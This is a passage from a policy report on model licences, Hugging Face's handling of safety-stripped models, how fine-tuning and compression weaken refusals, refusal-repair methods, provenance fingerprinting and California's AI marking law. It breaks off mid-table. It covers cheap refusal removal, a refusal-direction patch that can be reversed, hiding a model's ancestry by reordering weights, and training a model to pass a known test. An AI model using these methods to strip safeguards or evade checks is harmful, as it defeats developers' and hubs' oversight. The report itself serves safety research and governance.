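Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a tool that checks whether a model's declared licence conflicts with the application's and suggests a compatible replacement. It found one for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications. But a developer who accepted the suggestion might still have to supply the model's licence text or write the use restrictions into customer terms. LicenseRec also relies on the declared labels, so it can't detect a restricted model mislabelled as MIT.

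*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* presents a tool that traces licence terms through several generations of models. It applies eight rules to a map of 908,449 models and shows which ancestor a restriction came from, for instance that a model inherited its terms from Meta's Llama 3. The tool flagged 55 per cent of the models, but that figure includes models flagged for missing or inconsistent metadata, and the paper describes the results as indications of risk rather than legal judgments. With such a tool, the company in the example chain could have traced the compressed model back to the developer's licence if both uploaders had named the parent model.

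Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to predict missing licences from a model's configuration file and tags. It was right 74 per cent of the time on models it had not seen. That may be accurate enough for research on the whole ecosystem, but not for a company deciding whether it may use a particular model. The program was also trained on labels that uploaders had chosen, including wrong ones, so it predicts what an uploader would probably have entered, which may not be what the parent model's licence requires.

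A more ambitious approach is to give each model an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory that can list the model's datasets, parent models and licences in a standard format. Two software standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now support these inventories. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a program that produces them in the SPDX format, and says that practical tools for this remain scarce.

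*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) describes ALOHA, a tool that builds inventories from existing model cards. If an uploader left the licence out of the card, ALOHA cannot recover it from there. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a program that avoids this problem by recording the datasets and other details during training. The program signs the record so that others can detect changes, but a later uploader could still publish the weights without the record.

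Hubs are better placed to prevent that because every uploader has to use their forms. Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a project's sources beside its own and warn users when they conflict. They found no tool that tracks licences from one site to the other. They also advise developers who need users to comply to use contracts or gated downloads as well as licence labels, though someone who downloads the files can still repost them elsewhere.

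The company could use any of these systems to learn that the developer had imposed a preservation duty, but it would still have to test the model to find out whether the hobbyist had complied.

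## Models with safety training removed, and what hubs do about them

People who strip out a model's refusals do it on purpose and often advertise it, whereas a missing licence label can be an oversight. If the model's terms forbid circumventing its safeguards, each stripped version is fairly direct evidence that someone ignored those terms. Researchers have found thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face. The site can remove them without going to court, but it has taken down some and left very similar ones up.

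### How many there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census of safety-stripped language models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for telltale keywords, went through the pages of 15 prolific producers, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. They found 3,471 original models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately removed, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. There were about 2.4 compressed copies per original on average, but the number varied widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine each.

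Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies of models stripped of safety training. The largest made 36 per cent and takes requests from users. Another converts so many models of every kind that stripped ones are only 6 per cent of its output. At least 1,055 accounts produced the stripped models themselves. Of these, 61 per cent published just one, and only 24 per cent also made compressed copies. A ban on circumvention therefore does not cover most of the people who spread these models, because compressing a model that someone else has stripped does not circumvent anything. Those people may still have to pass on the original licence.

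People are producing models with safety training removed at a faster rate. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models of this kind a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when new software had made removing the training much easier. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under one common label for stripped models, up from about 600 in 2024.

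The census is limited because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, and because a keyword search mostly finds models whose makers describe them openly. The search would miss the model made by the hobbyist in the example chain, who weakened its refusals without knowing it.

In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar total using a different method. They identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. They mapped how 17,104 models were related to one another and to their training datasets, then used 1,218 labelled models to train a program to infer the status of the rest. For example, a model made by fine-tuning an unsafe model on harmful text was probably unsafe too, even if its page didn't mention it. They tested a random sample of 84 identified models, and all were uncensored. This means that probably fewer than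 4 per cent of the identified models were mislabelled, although the test didn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

The two totals are close mostly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had been downloaded more than 19 million times, but it had no safeguards to remove, so it can't be evidence of a broken licence. The 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs census are a better measure of how often people deliberately remove safeguards.

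The 12,182 stripped models, counting originals, copies and merges, still make up only about 0.4 per cent of the 2.9 million models on the hub that RedMonk scanned in May 2026. Most people who modify models have no reason to remove the refusals, so the small share doesn't show that licences are holding them back.

### Llama and Qwen compared

If bans on circumvention worked, families with such bans should produce fewer stripped models than similar families without them. Meta's terms for some Llama versions include a ban, while Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which allows any modification. 10a Labs found that 57 per cent of the stripped models came from Western base models and 38 per cent from Chinese ones, and gave each family's share within those groups. Multiplying the two gives a rough share of the total:

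| Family | Calculation | Share of stripped models | Terms on removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 57% × 52% | About 30% | Banned in some versions |
| Qwen | 38% × 80% | About 30% | Mostly Apache 2.0, so no ban |
| Gemma | 57% × 17% | About 10% | Older versions ban circumventing "safety filters" |

The census can't show whether Meta's ban made a difference, although at first sight it made none. Judging that requires the proportion of each family's derivatives that people stripped, and the census doesn't count all the derivatives. If Qwen had twice as many derivatives as Llama, equal numbers of stripped models would mean that people stripped Qwen half as often, and the ban would seem to have backfired. If Qwen had half as many, the ban would seem to have worked.

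The families were also popular at different times. Chinese models accounted for 1 per cent of new stripped models in the first quarter of 2024 and 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs thinks people turned to Qwen because it was widely used and easy to get. That is more plausible than people suddenly choosing it for its Apache 2.0 licence, but a permissive licence may be one reason Qwen became so widely used.

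A single producer can shift these shares noticeably. The account with 192 originals took 61 per cent of its base models from Chinese families, and other people's copies of its work make up about 14 per cent of the census. If those copies are split between families as the originals are, they account for about nine of the 38 percentage points for Chinese models.

The Llama figure also combines versions with and without the ban. Gemma is slightly better evidence, because Google's ban applied to the older models. A 10 per cent share is roughly 1,200 repositories, so many people were not deterred, though some could argue that trained refusals aren't "safety filters". Comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0, would be more informative because the developer is the same but the licence is different. A researcher would still have to adjust for each model's popularity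 and for the general rise in stripping.

There is some evidence that licence terms can influence people who read them and take them seriously. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a November study of refusal removal, Young (2026) withheld five stripped Gemma 2 models because Google's policy might forbid sharing them, but released the stripped Gemma 4 models. Google's terms didn't keep such models off Hugging Face, where other people had already published stripped versions of the same Gemma 2 model.

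Young also kept the original licence on each released model and added OpenRAIL's use restrictions to those under Apache 2.0. The Apache models therefore carry a notice and a list of forbidden uses, but their refusals have been removed, and Young broke no term in either licence.

Some applications built on uncensored models also breach the models' licences. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications built on 98 uncensored open models, for purposes including erotic role-play and writing malicious code. At least 25.5 per cent of the models (about 25) were used in ways that broke their licences.

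### What Hugging Face has removed

Hugging Face does not screen for uncensored models before people publish them, and acts only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. It has never needed a licence to act against a model. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company's chief executive first offered to keep it online with more warnings and less convenient access. Staff then blocked it completely, although the site had no content policy that covered such a model.

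The following year, the company did rely on a licence. Someone had used a voice-conversion project to build a model that could imitate China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing anything. Section 4 of the project's licence prohibited "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale found that Hugging Face removed the model and cited that section. The company had redacted its record of the takedown request. After press coverage, it restored part of the text and said that the rightsholder had made the request. It remains unclear whether Chinese officials were behind the request.

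Hugging Face enforced an upstream developer's condition against a later modifier without asking a court whether the developer had any copyright in the weights or whether the modifier had agreed to any terms. This is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants licence terms to follow modified models.

The removal of a Xi Jinping singing model is also a good reason to be wary of hubs as enforcers. The ban on politics was vague and the model was arguably satire. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a co-founder also cited the site's rule against impersonating people without consent, yet similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Gorwa and Veale point out that Hugging Face has no closed list of licences it will enforce, so any clause a developer invents could become grounds for removal. They also note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms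 to enforce their terms proportionately. A duty to preserve refusals would be less open to political abuse than a ban on politics, but the hub's staff would have to decide how much a model's refusals could be weakened before it broke the licence.

More recent decisions have been just as hard to predict. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that was advertised in its name for offensive cyber work. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that other stripped models by the same creator were still available, as were other people's models described as built for hacking. The hub hosted more than 6,500 stripped models in July. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one of those advertised for attacks.

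Hugging Face's policy partly explains this. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* that the site bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Lin and colleagues treat publishing an uncensored model as a violation of Hugging Face's policy. But a general-purpose model that no longer refuses requests isn't obviously "designed" for any particular purpose. If Hugging Face judges models by how they are advertised, a creator can avoid removal by choosing a name that doesn't suggest harmful use.

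### What its terms require of uploaders

Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), content that comes with a "reasonable and customary license" is meant to stay under that licence when others use or distribute it, and neither the user nor Hugging Face may remove the reference to the licence. ConductAtlas' *Open Source License Preservation* recorded the same clause in May 2026.

This clause could help where a developer's own licence fails. In the example chain, the person who compressed the hobbyist's model and left the licence field blank may never have agreed to the developer's terms. But anyone who uploads to Hugging Face has accepted its terms, so Hugging Face could take the copy down for breach of contract without showing that copyright covers the weights. However, the clause protects only the licence notice. If the hobbyist kept the developer's label on the page, the clause would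 not require the model's refusals to work.

The content policy may offer less support than it once did. In 2023 it restricted content that violated "an applicable License", as Gorwa and Veale recorded. The intellectual-property category in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, from May 2026, refers to infringing a third party's intellectual property rights. A developer who complained under that category would again have to argue that it owns the weights. An uploader can also contest a takedown notice. The complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to the rule quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, so the developer might still have to go to court.

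One rule in the policy comes close to a safeguard duty. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it could generate material that sexually exploits children or promotes terrorism. ConductAtlas labels this as a rule for Australian users. Someone who removes a model's refusals and adds no other protection has plainly increased that risk. The rule applies to anyone who uploads a model, so it could cover someone who only compresses one, whereas NVIDIA's guardrail clause applied only to people who weakened a safeguard. But the rule covers only two kinds of material, and people could easily disagree about which steps are "appropriate".

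The rapid growth in stripped models doesn't seem to have led to new rules. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by its last capture, on 21 October 2026. A change of owner may matter more. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced in September that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The main model hub would then belong to a company that licenses its own models, some still under terms with a guardrail clause. NVIDIA could enforce that clause on its own site far more cheaply than in court. But it has been dropping the clause from newer licences, and Huang promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models from every developer, so there is little reason to expect a crackdown.

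### Why copies outlast removal

Deleting an original model does not remove copies on other accounts. Under Hugging Face's terms, when someone closes an account, the company tries to delete that person's repositories within 90 days but does not delete copies that other users have made. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other major platforms.

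Even removing a large distributor may achieve less than it seems to. One of the three accounts that dominate the 10a Labs census had published 936 compressed copies. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many, so some may now be hard to find.

Announcing a removal in advance makes it less effective, because users have time to save copies. 404 Media reported that Civitai announced its 2025 ban on models of real people shortly before deleting them, and that the announcement sped up users' effort to save copies. Licensors have the same problem when they give people time to fix a breach, though fairness to accidental violators is a good reason to allow that time anyway.

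Application developers often get stripped models from sources other than Hugging Face, so a ban on that hub alone would not stop them from getting the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classified a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. Of all the projects, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, in their instructions, while only 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models accounted for 30 per cent of the projects, mainly because Ollama made it available with a single command.

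### Powers that a licensor lacks

Unlike a model's developer, a hub can delete a file from its servers in minutes, suspend the uploader's account, and apply one rule to every model it hosts, including those under permissive licences.

Hugging Face also lists "unranking" among its measures, according to ConductAtlas. Making a model harder to find would probably reduce casual downloads without provoking the rush to save copies that followed Civitai's ban, but it wouldn't stop anyone who already had a link.

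A few accounts do much of the copying, so hubs have an obvious place to start. A rule for the three largest distributors of compressed copies would affect more than half of those copies, while a rule for the 22 most prolific producers would affect 31 per cent of the originals. Hugging Face could let these accounts stay if they carried over the parent model's licence and stated on the page that someone had removed the model's refusals. That would be a fairly small burden for the distributor whose output is mostly ordinary models. If the rules became too strict, other people could set up similar conversion services, but they would have to build an audience first.

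Hubs have the most control over tools that run on their own servers, because they can add a filter or switch a tool off. They have made little use of this control so far. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported in July on a European watchdog's study of image tools on the site. Seven of the nine top tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation.

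A hub could also refuse to list a derivative until its uploader published the results of a safety test. The hobbyist would then have learned about the damage before anyone else downloaded the model. A licensor could write the same requirement into its terms, but it would have to pursue each person who ignored it.

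## Whether safety behaviour can be measured, kept and restored after fine-tuning

Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose, but a licence duty to preserve safety behaviour would also bind people who weaken refusals by accident. An honest fine-tuner could often comply, because some repairs take only minutes. Checking compliance is harder, because small drops in the refusal rate are difficult to tell from chance and the result depends on which requests and which judge the checker uses.

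### How much ordinary changes weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave harmful responses more often. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that training on either dataset also made Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B comply with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests. When the researchers trained the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions, it lost much less safety. This suggests that the loss comes mostly from unfamiliar material rather than from training itself.

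Narrow practical tasks can have the same effect. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained three chat models on harmless data and measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After database queries | After school maths | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 |
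| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 |

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that both of the 8B models it tested ended training about as safe as they began. The researchers trained four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety generally fell early in training and then recovered, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. Both studies trained the same Llama 8B model on the same maths problems, but used different harmful requests and judges.

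These researchers chose their own training recipes, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face. On average, eight relatives of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B chat model scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model. But one of the eight was the base model from which Meta had made the chat model, and another had been deliberately altered to remove its refusals. Without those two, the average loss was 3.3 points, and one of the remaining six scored 6.2 points higher than the chat model. Four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B lost no safety on average, but they refused harmless requests about 20 points more often.

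The deliberately altered Llama model scored only 1.9 points below the chat version, so this test may not separate deliberate removal from ordinary drift well. Han and Takahashi used three AI models as judges, which all agreed on 22 per cent of the responses.

Compression can also weaken refusals. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and compression setting. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while output quality held steady or nearly so. Testing only output quality would have missed these drops.

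Compression can also reduce a model's compliance with jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get past refusals. In Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the compliance rate was 10.3 percentage points lower for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B than for the original. In both studies, refusals changed only slightly with a common 4-bit format called Q4_K_M. Whoever compressed the hobbyist's model could reduce the risk by choosing that format, but would still have to test the result.

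If a duty ignored intent, whether someone breached it would depend partly on luck. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, the same training recipe produced a Llama model that complied with either 73 or 82 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. A fairer duty would require people to test a model before publishing it and repair it if it failed, because a hobbyist can't control the seed but can decide whether to run a test.

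### Three ways to repair a model

Refusals seem easy to restore for much the same reason they are easy to break. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that routes harmful requests to refusals. If so, a repair would only have to restore that mechanism, without reteaching the model what is harmful.

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, build a repair adapter that people can reuse on different fine-tuned versions of a model:

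1. They take a model with good safety behaviour and make a copy with weakened refusals.
2. They train an adapter on the weakened copy so that it responds to harmful requests as the safe model does, while still answering harmless ones.
3. They keep the adapter only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones.
4. They attach it to the fine-tuned model. In each layer ℓ the adapter adds a correction α<sub>ℓ</sub>ΔW<sub>ℓ</sub>, and they adjust only its strength, α<sub>ℓ</sub>, using a few safety examples from the new model's field.

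Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate across five models and four tasks from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent, and that repairing the models with an adapter lowered it to 28.4 per cent. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90 per cent. Building the adapter took 3,000 safety examples, but a developer could do that once and publish the adapter with the model, so that a hobbyist would only need to do the last step of the repair. The adapter works only on models with a compatible architecture, and they tested it only on single text requests, not on longer conversations.

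These figures may overstate SafeGene's benefit, because all four tasks trained the models to give short, fixed answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on yes/no or multiple-choice questions often gave the same kind of answer to harmful requests. Their AI judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. One of their datasets was also among SafeGene's four, so some of the damage SafeGene repaired may have been meaningless replies marked as unsafe, although Wang and colleagues used different judges.

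Zhang and colleagues restore a fine-tuned model's safety behaviour by training it on a single example. They wrote refusals to 256 harmful requests with the help of a chat model, then used an algorithm to find the example that best restored the original model's refusals without changing its answers on the new task. The chosen example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a brief refusal. Training on it ten times takes a minute or two on a graphics processor.

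After this repair, all nine fine-tuned models in the table refused more harmful requests than the originals had, and none lost more than 0.3 points on its task. The attack success rate of the Llama model trained on chat summaries fell from 30.9 per cent to zero. Since the repaired models are more cautious than the originals, a careful user would check that they still answer harmless requests. The method also worked on models trained on harmful examples, so a company could use it on a model whose safety training someone else had removed. But removing safety training is just as cheap as restoring it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compromised a GPT model with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20.

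Han and Takahashi's method needs no training. They run harmful and harmless requests through the original chat model and record its internal state at the end of each one. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful state gives a direction, *v*, which they scale to length 1. They then change selected weight matrices by

ΔW = λ*v*(*v*ᵀW).

This strengthens the part of each matrix's output that points along *v*. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the small models, that part grows by 20 per cent. Finding *v* takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and the resulting patch can be loaded onto other derivatives of the same model.

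The patch raised the Llama group's safety score by 8.5 points, more than the group had lost, while acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1 points. But three of the eight models got worse overall. On derivatives of a 27B Qwen model, safety rose by 5.6 points, while acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. Publishing the patch also lets anyone reverse its sign to weaken refusals.

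A fine-tuner could also try to protect refusals during training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a method that preserves the internal structure behind them. Two models trained on maths with this method kept much more of their safety than they did with ordinary LoRA.

The hobbyist is best placed in the example chain to repair the model, because they have the full-precision weights and know which model they started from. The company has only a compressed copy with no named parent, so it can't use methods that need the original. If the hobbyist repaired the model, the second person would still have to test the compressed version, because compression can again change which requests the model refuses.

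### A clause that someone could test

Instead of NVIDIA's "substantially similar" standard, a licence could set a number:

> Anyone who publishes a Derivative must first test it and the Original Model on the same harmful requests. If the Derivative's refusal rate is more than *d* percentage points below the Original Model's, they must repair the Derivative before publishing it.

Each modified model is compared with the original developer's model because small losses add up. If the rule allowed a two-point loss from the previous version, a model could lose ten points over five generations without anyone breaking the rule.

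Suppose that both models refuse about 95 per cent of harmful requests, and that each answers a separate random sample of *n* requests. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their refusal rates is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / *n*).

With 300 requests per model, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, too wide to test a two-point limit. If the original refused 285 requests and the derivative 276, the measured fall would be three points, but the true change could be anything from a one-point improvement to a seven-point fall. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 900 requests per model.

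Giving both models the same requests makes the test more precise, because only the requests on which their results differ add uncertainty. If the results differ on a fraction *c* of *n* requests and the overall rates are about equal, the margin of error becomes 1.96 × √(*c*/*n*). If the results differ on 5 per cent of requests, 300 requests give a margin of 2.5 percentage points, and about 480 give a margin of two.

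Some differences between a model and its compressed copies are inevitable. Kaya found that 8-bit copies gave a different result from the original on 3 to 10 per cent of requests, even though their overall rates did not change significantly. Almost everyone who compressed a model would therefore breach a clause that required derivatives to keep every individual refusal.

The licence also has to say who has the burden of proof. If fine-tuners must prove that the fall is less than two points, a model with no real loss would fail about half the time, even with 900 requests per model. An 80 per cent chance of passing would require about 1,900 requests per model, or about 1,000 if both models answer the same requests and differ on 5 per cent of them. If the developer must prove that the fall is more than two points, a measured fall of almost four points would not be enough proof with 900 requests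 per model.

A licence could avoid sampling error by defining compliance as the score on one fixed list of test prompts. Kaya got identical text when rerunning the same model with random variation turned off, so two people using the same software and settings should get the same score. But the duty would then protect only the model's refusals of prompts on that list.

Someone also has to decide which replies count as refusals. Kaya's AI judge agreed with human labels on 78 to 90 per cent of replies. In a test where Kaya supplied the first words of a harmful reply, compression made one model more likely to continue it, by 6 percentage points according to the judge and 19 according to the human labels. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, also found that results for borderline replies depended heavily on the judge. A licence should therefore name the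 judge and its version. People should check the replies on which the two models' results differ, and a sample of the rest.

With judges this unreliable, a two-point limit is too strict. A limit of five points, the margin within which Kaya treated two models as equivalent, would be easier to defend. A test with 300 requests per model would have about an 80 per cent chance of showing that a model with no real loss met this limit. It would still detect most of the losses in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

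### Passing the test without being safe

Someone who knows the test requests could train a model to refuse those and little else. A testing laboratory could keep the requests secret and publish similar ones for practice, but fine-tuners could not be sure in advance that their models would pass.

The test also has to include more than plain requests. In Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, a medical version of Llama 2 refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but an automated attack that searches for wording to defeat refusals succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Strengthening the original model's refusal direction, much as Han and Takahashi do, cut this to 4 per cent.

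A model that refused everything would also pass, so the clause needs a second limit, on how often the model refuses harmless requests. Kaya's compressed Llama model complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, but its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style rose by 5.7 points. When Han and Takahashi tried an earlier repair method, SafetyLock, on their Llama group, safety improved by 5.8 points but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 13.8.

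Counting refusals can also make a harmless model look unsafe. A model trained on multiple-choice questions might answer "B" when someone asks how to build a bomb, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The clause would work better if it limited the increase in harmful answers rather than the fall in refusals.

Some people, such as the hospital toxicologists in the earlier example, have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A licence could exempt named topics if the fine-tuner restricted access or added a filter, but this would make sense only for models that stay private.

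The clause has no effect if the original model, like Mistral-7B-v0.1, had no safety training. A minimum refusal rate would fix this, but it would require hobbyists to add protection that the developer never supplied. Many developers publish both a base model and a safety-trained chat version, so a fine-tuner accused of weakening the chat version could claim to have started from the base model. In Han and Takahashi's tests, Meta's base model scored 17.5 points lower on safety than its chat version, so this defence could decide the case.

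### Tracing a model to its parent

The simplest ancestry test compares two models' weights. It works because fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to its parent's. If developers trained two models separately from different random starting weights, the models' weights should be almost unrelated. Treated as independent random numbers, two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of such weights, the size in the earlier LoRA example, would typically have a correlation of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. A correlation of 0.9 would be practically impossible by chance.

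False matches should be very rare when a tester has both sets of weights. Missed matches are more likely, because someone can hide a model's origin by reordering its internal units and the weights connected to them. The model gives the same answers, but the simple correlation between the two sets of weights disappears. A tester would have to undo the reordering or compare features it does not affect. The test would also miss many models trained only on another model's outputs.

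If the suspect model runs on another company's servers, the developer can't compare weights. The developer could prepare by training a fingerprint into its model before release, such as an unusual reply to a secret prompt. If the company's service gave the same reply, that would be good evidence that the suspect model was derived from the developer's, provided that unrelated models don't give it. Failure to get that reply would prove little, because later fine-tuning might have erased the fingerprint or a filter might have blocked it.

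Even a low error rate produces many wrong matches when a developer searches a whole hub. Suppose a test finds 95 per cent of a model's derivatives and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of other models. On a hub with 2.9 million models, 10,000 of them derivatives, it would find 9,500 of these and wrongly match about 2,900 others. Nearly a quarter of its matches would be wrong. The developer would be safer testing only models it already had reason to suspect and confirming each match by a second method. It would also need separate error rates for fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies, since each changes the weights differently.

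A correct match shows that two models are related, but not who modified the weights or whether that person accepted a licence. It also may not show whether a derivative came from the base model or the chat version, because those two are closely related. A derivative will often be closer to the version it came from, but heavy fine-tuning or merging could make the difference hard to detect.

In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* suggested that fingerprints and watermarks in a model's output might eventually help to track licence breaches, but said that viable ways to trace models were lacking. Newer tools such as modelDNA address part of the problem. Output watermarks are less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can remove or forge them with fairly simple processing.

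### Building resistance into the weights

A developer that can't trace breaches could instead try to make the model harder to misuse before releasing it. Some researchers use "unlearning" to suppress harmful knowledge and make it hard to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

Removing harmful material from the data before training looks more robust, because a fine-tuner then has to supply the missing knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, this may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simpler ones, such as offensive text. Developers can't be sure of finding every harmful document in a very large dataset, and they may remove useful material too, since coding skills that help attackers also help ordinary programmers. Filtering would probably do little to fix the hobbyist's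 role-play model if its main fault was abusive dialogue.

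## Laws that prescribe licence terms or regulate modifiers directly

A statute can bind people who never accepted a licence and who need no permission to use a model's weights. California first tried to make a safeguard follow AI systems by prescribing licence terms, then extended the duty to almost everyone who offers such a system to the public. The European Union imposes duties directly on some people who modify models. Neither jurisdiction requires an ordinary fine-tuner to keep a model's refusals. California's law is still a useful test because it protects another safeguard that modifiers can remove, a hidden mark that identifies images, video and audio as AI-generated.

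### California's original licence rule

The legislature passed the California AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942. The Act required a "covered provider" to put a machine-readable mark in its system's non-text output, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A covered provider was anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users.

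According to the statutory text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, the Act also required a covered provider that licensed its system to make the licensee agree by contract to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

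A second law, AB 853, delayed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for sites that host models. The text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation for covered providers. The Attorney General and local government lawyers could sue for the penalty. They could seek an injunction and their legal costs against a licensee who kept using the system after losing the licence.

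These rules suited a company that had signed contracts with ten business customers, but they fitted published weights badly. A developer can't count the people who run downloaded copies, so it might not have known whether it had a million users. If it had that many and had used Apache 2.0, it had apparently broken the law on the day of release, because Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to keep a mark. It also could not revoke the licence, which it had made irrevocable. It could have chosen a different licence for its next model, but people with the old model could have kept relying on Apache 2.0.

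Revocation could still have had some effect if copyright did not cover the weights, because the statute imposed the duty to stop and a court could enforce it. But that duty applied only to a licensee whose licence the provider had revoked. Someone who got the weights from a mirror with no licence attached could have argued that they had never been a licensee.

### The dispute over revocation

In 2026 the legislature considered another amendment, SB 1000. The June draft kept the licence rule, shortened the deadline for ending a licence to 72 hours and limited it to "identifiable" licensees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) recorded no opposition to the bill on 16 June.

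GitHub, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla soon objected that mandatory revocation was incompatible with open-source licences, which people rely on to be permanent. The coalition also thought the requirement unnecessary, because the law already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the approach in the EU's transparency code of practice. According to GitHub, that code only requires developers of open models to tell downstream users about best practices in their documentation.

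Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that the coalition had not named any open-source system the law would affect. He argued that permissive licences let distributors add terms, and that the GPL already ends a user's rights when they break its terms. A developer could indeed add a marking clause to an MIT release, but the release would no longer have a standard licence that customers' lawyers recognise. His claim that no affected system is open source is harder to accept for image models. Black Forest Labs had released an image model under Apache 2.0 in January 2026, although a strict definition of open-source AI would also require information about its training data.

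Kühn's argument about the GPL is weaker. The GPL ends when someone breaks its own terms, and those terms allow modifications such as removing a mark. He also relies on section 12, the GPL's rule on conflicting obligations, but that section would avoid a contradiction only by stopping the developer from distributing the model.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, defended revocation for a different reason, calling termination "the only tool available" to stop a licensee from continuing indefinitely after removing the marks. This overstated the case, because the same bill extended the marking duty to small developers, including many modifiers, by removing the million-user threshold. But WITNESS had a point about people who strip the marks from a private copy and post the images. They don't offer a system to the public, so only the licence rule could reach them.

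### The duty to repair or stop

The legislature settled on a compromise, SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The table compares the original rules with the text published by CalMatters (2026).

| | SB 942, as passed in 2024 | Since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
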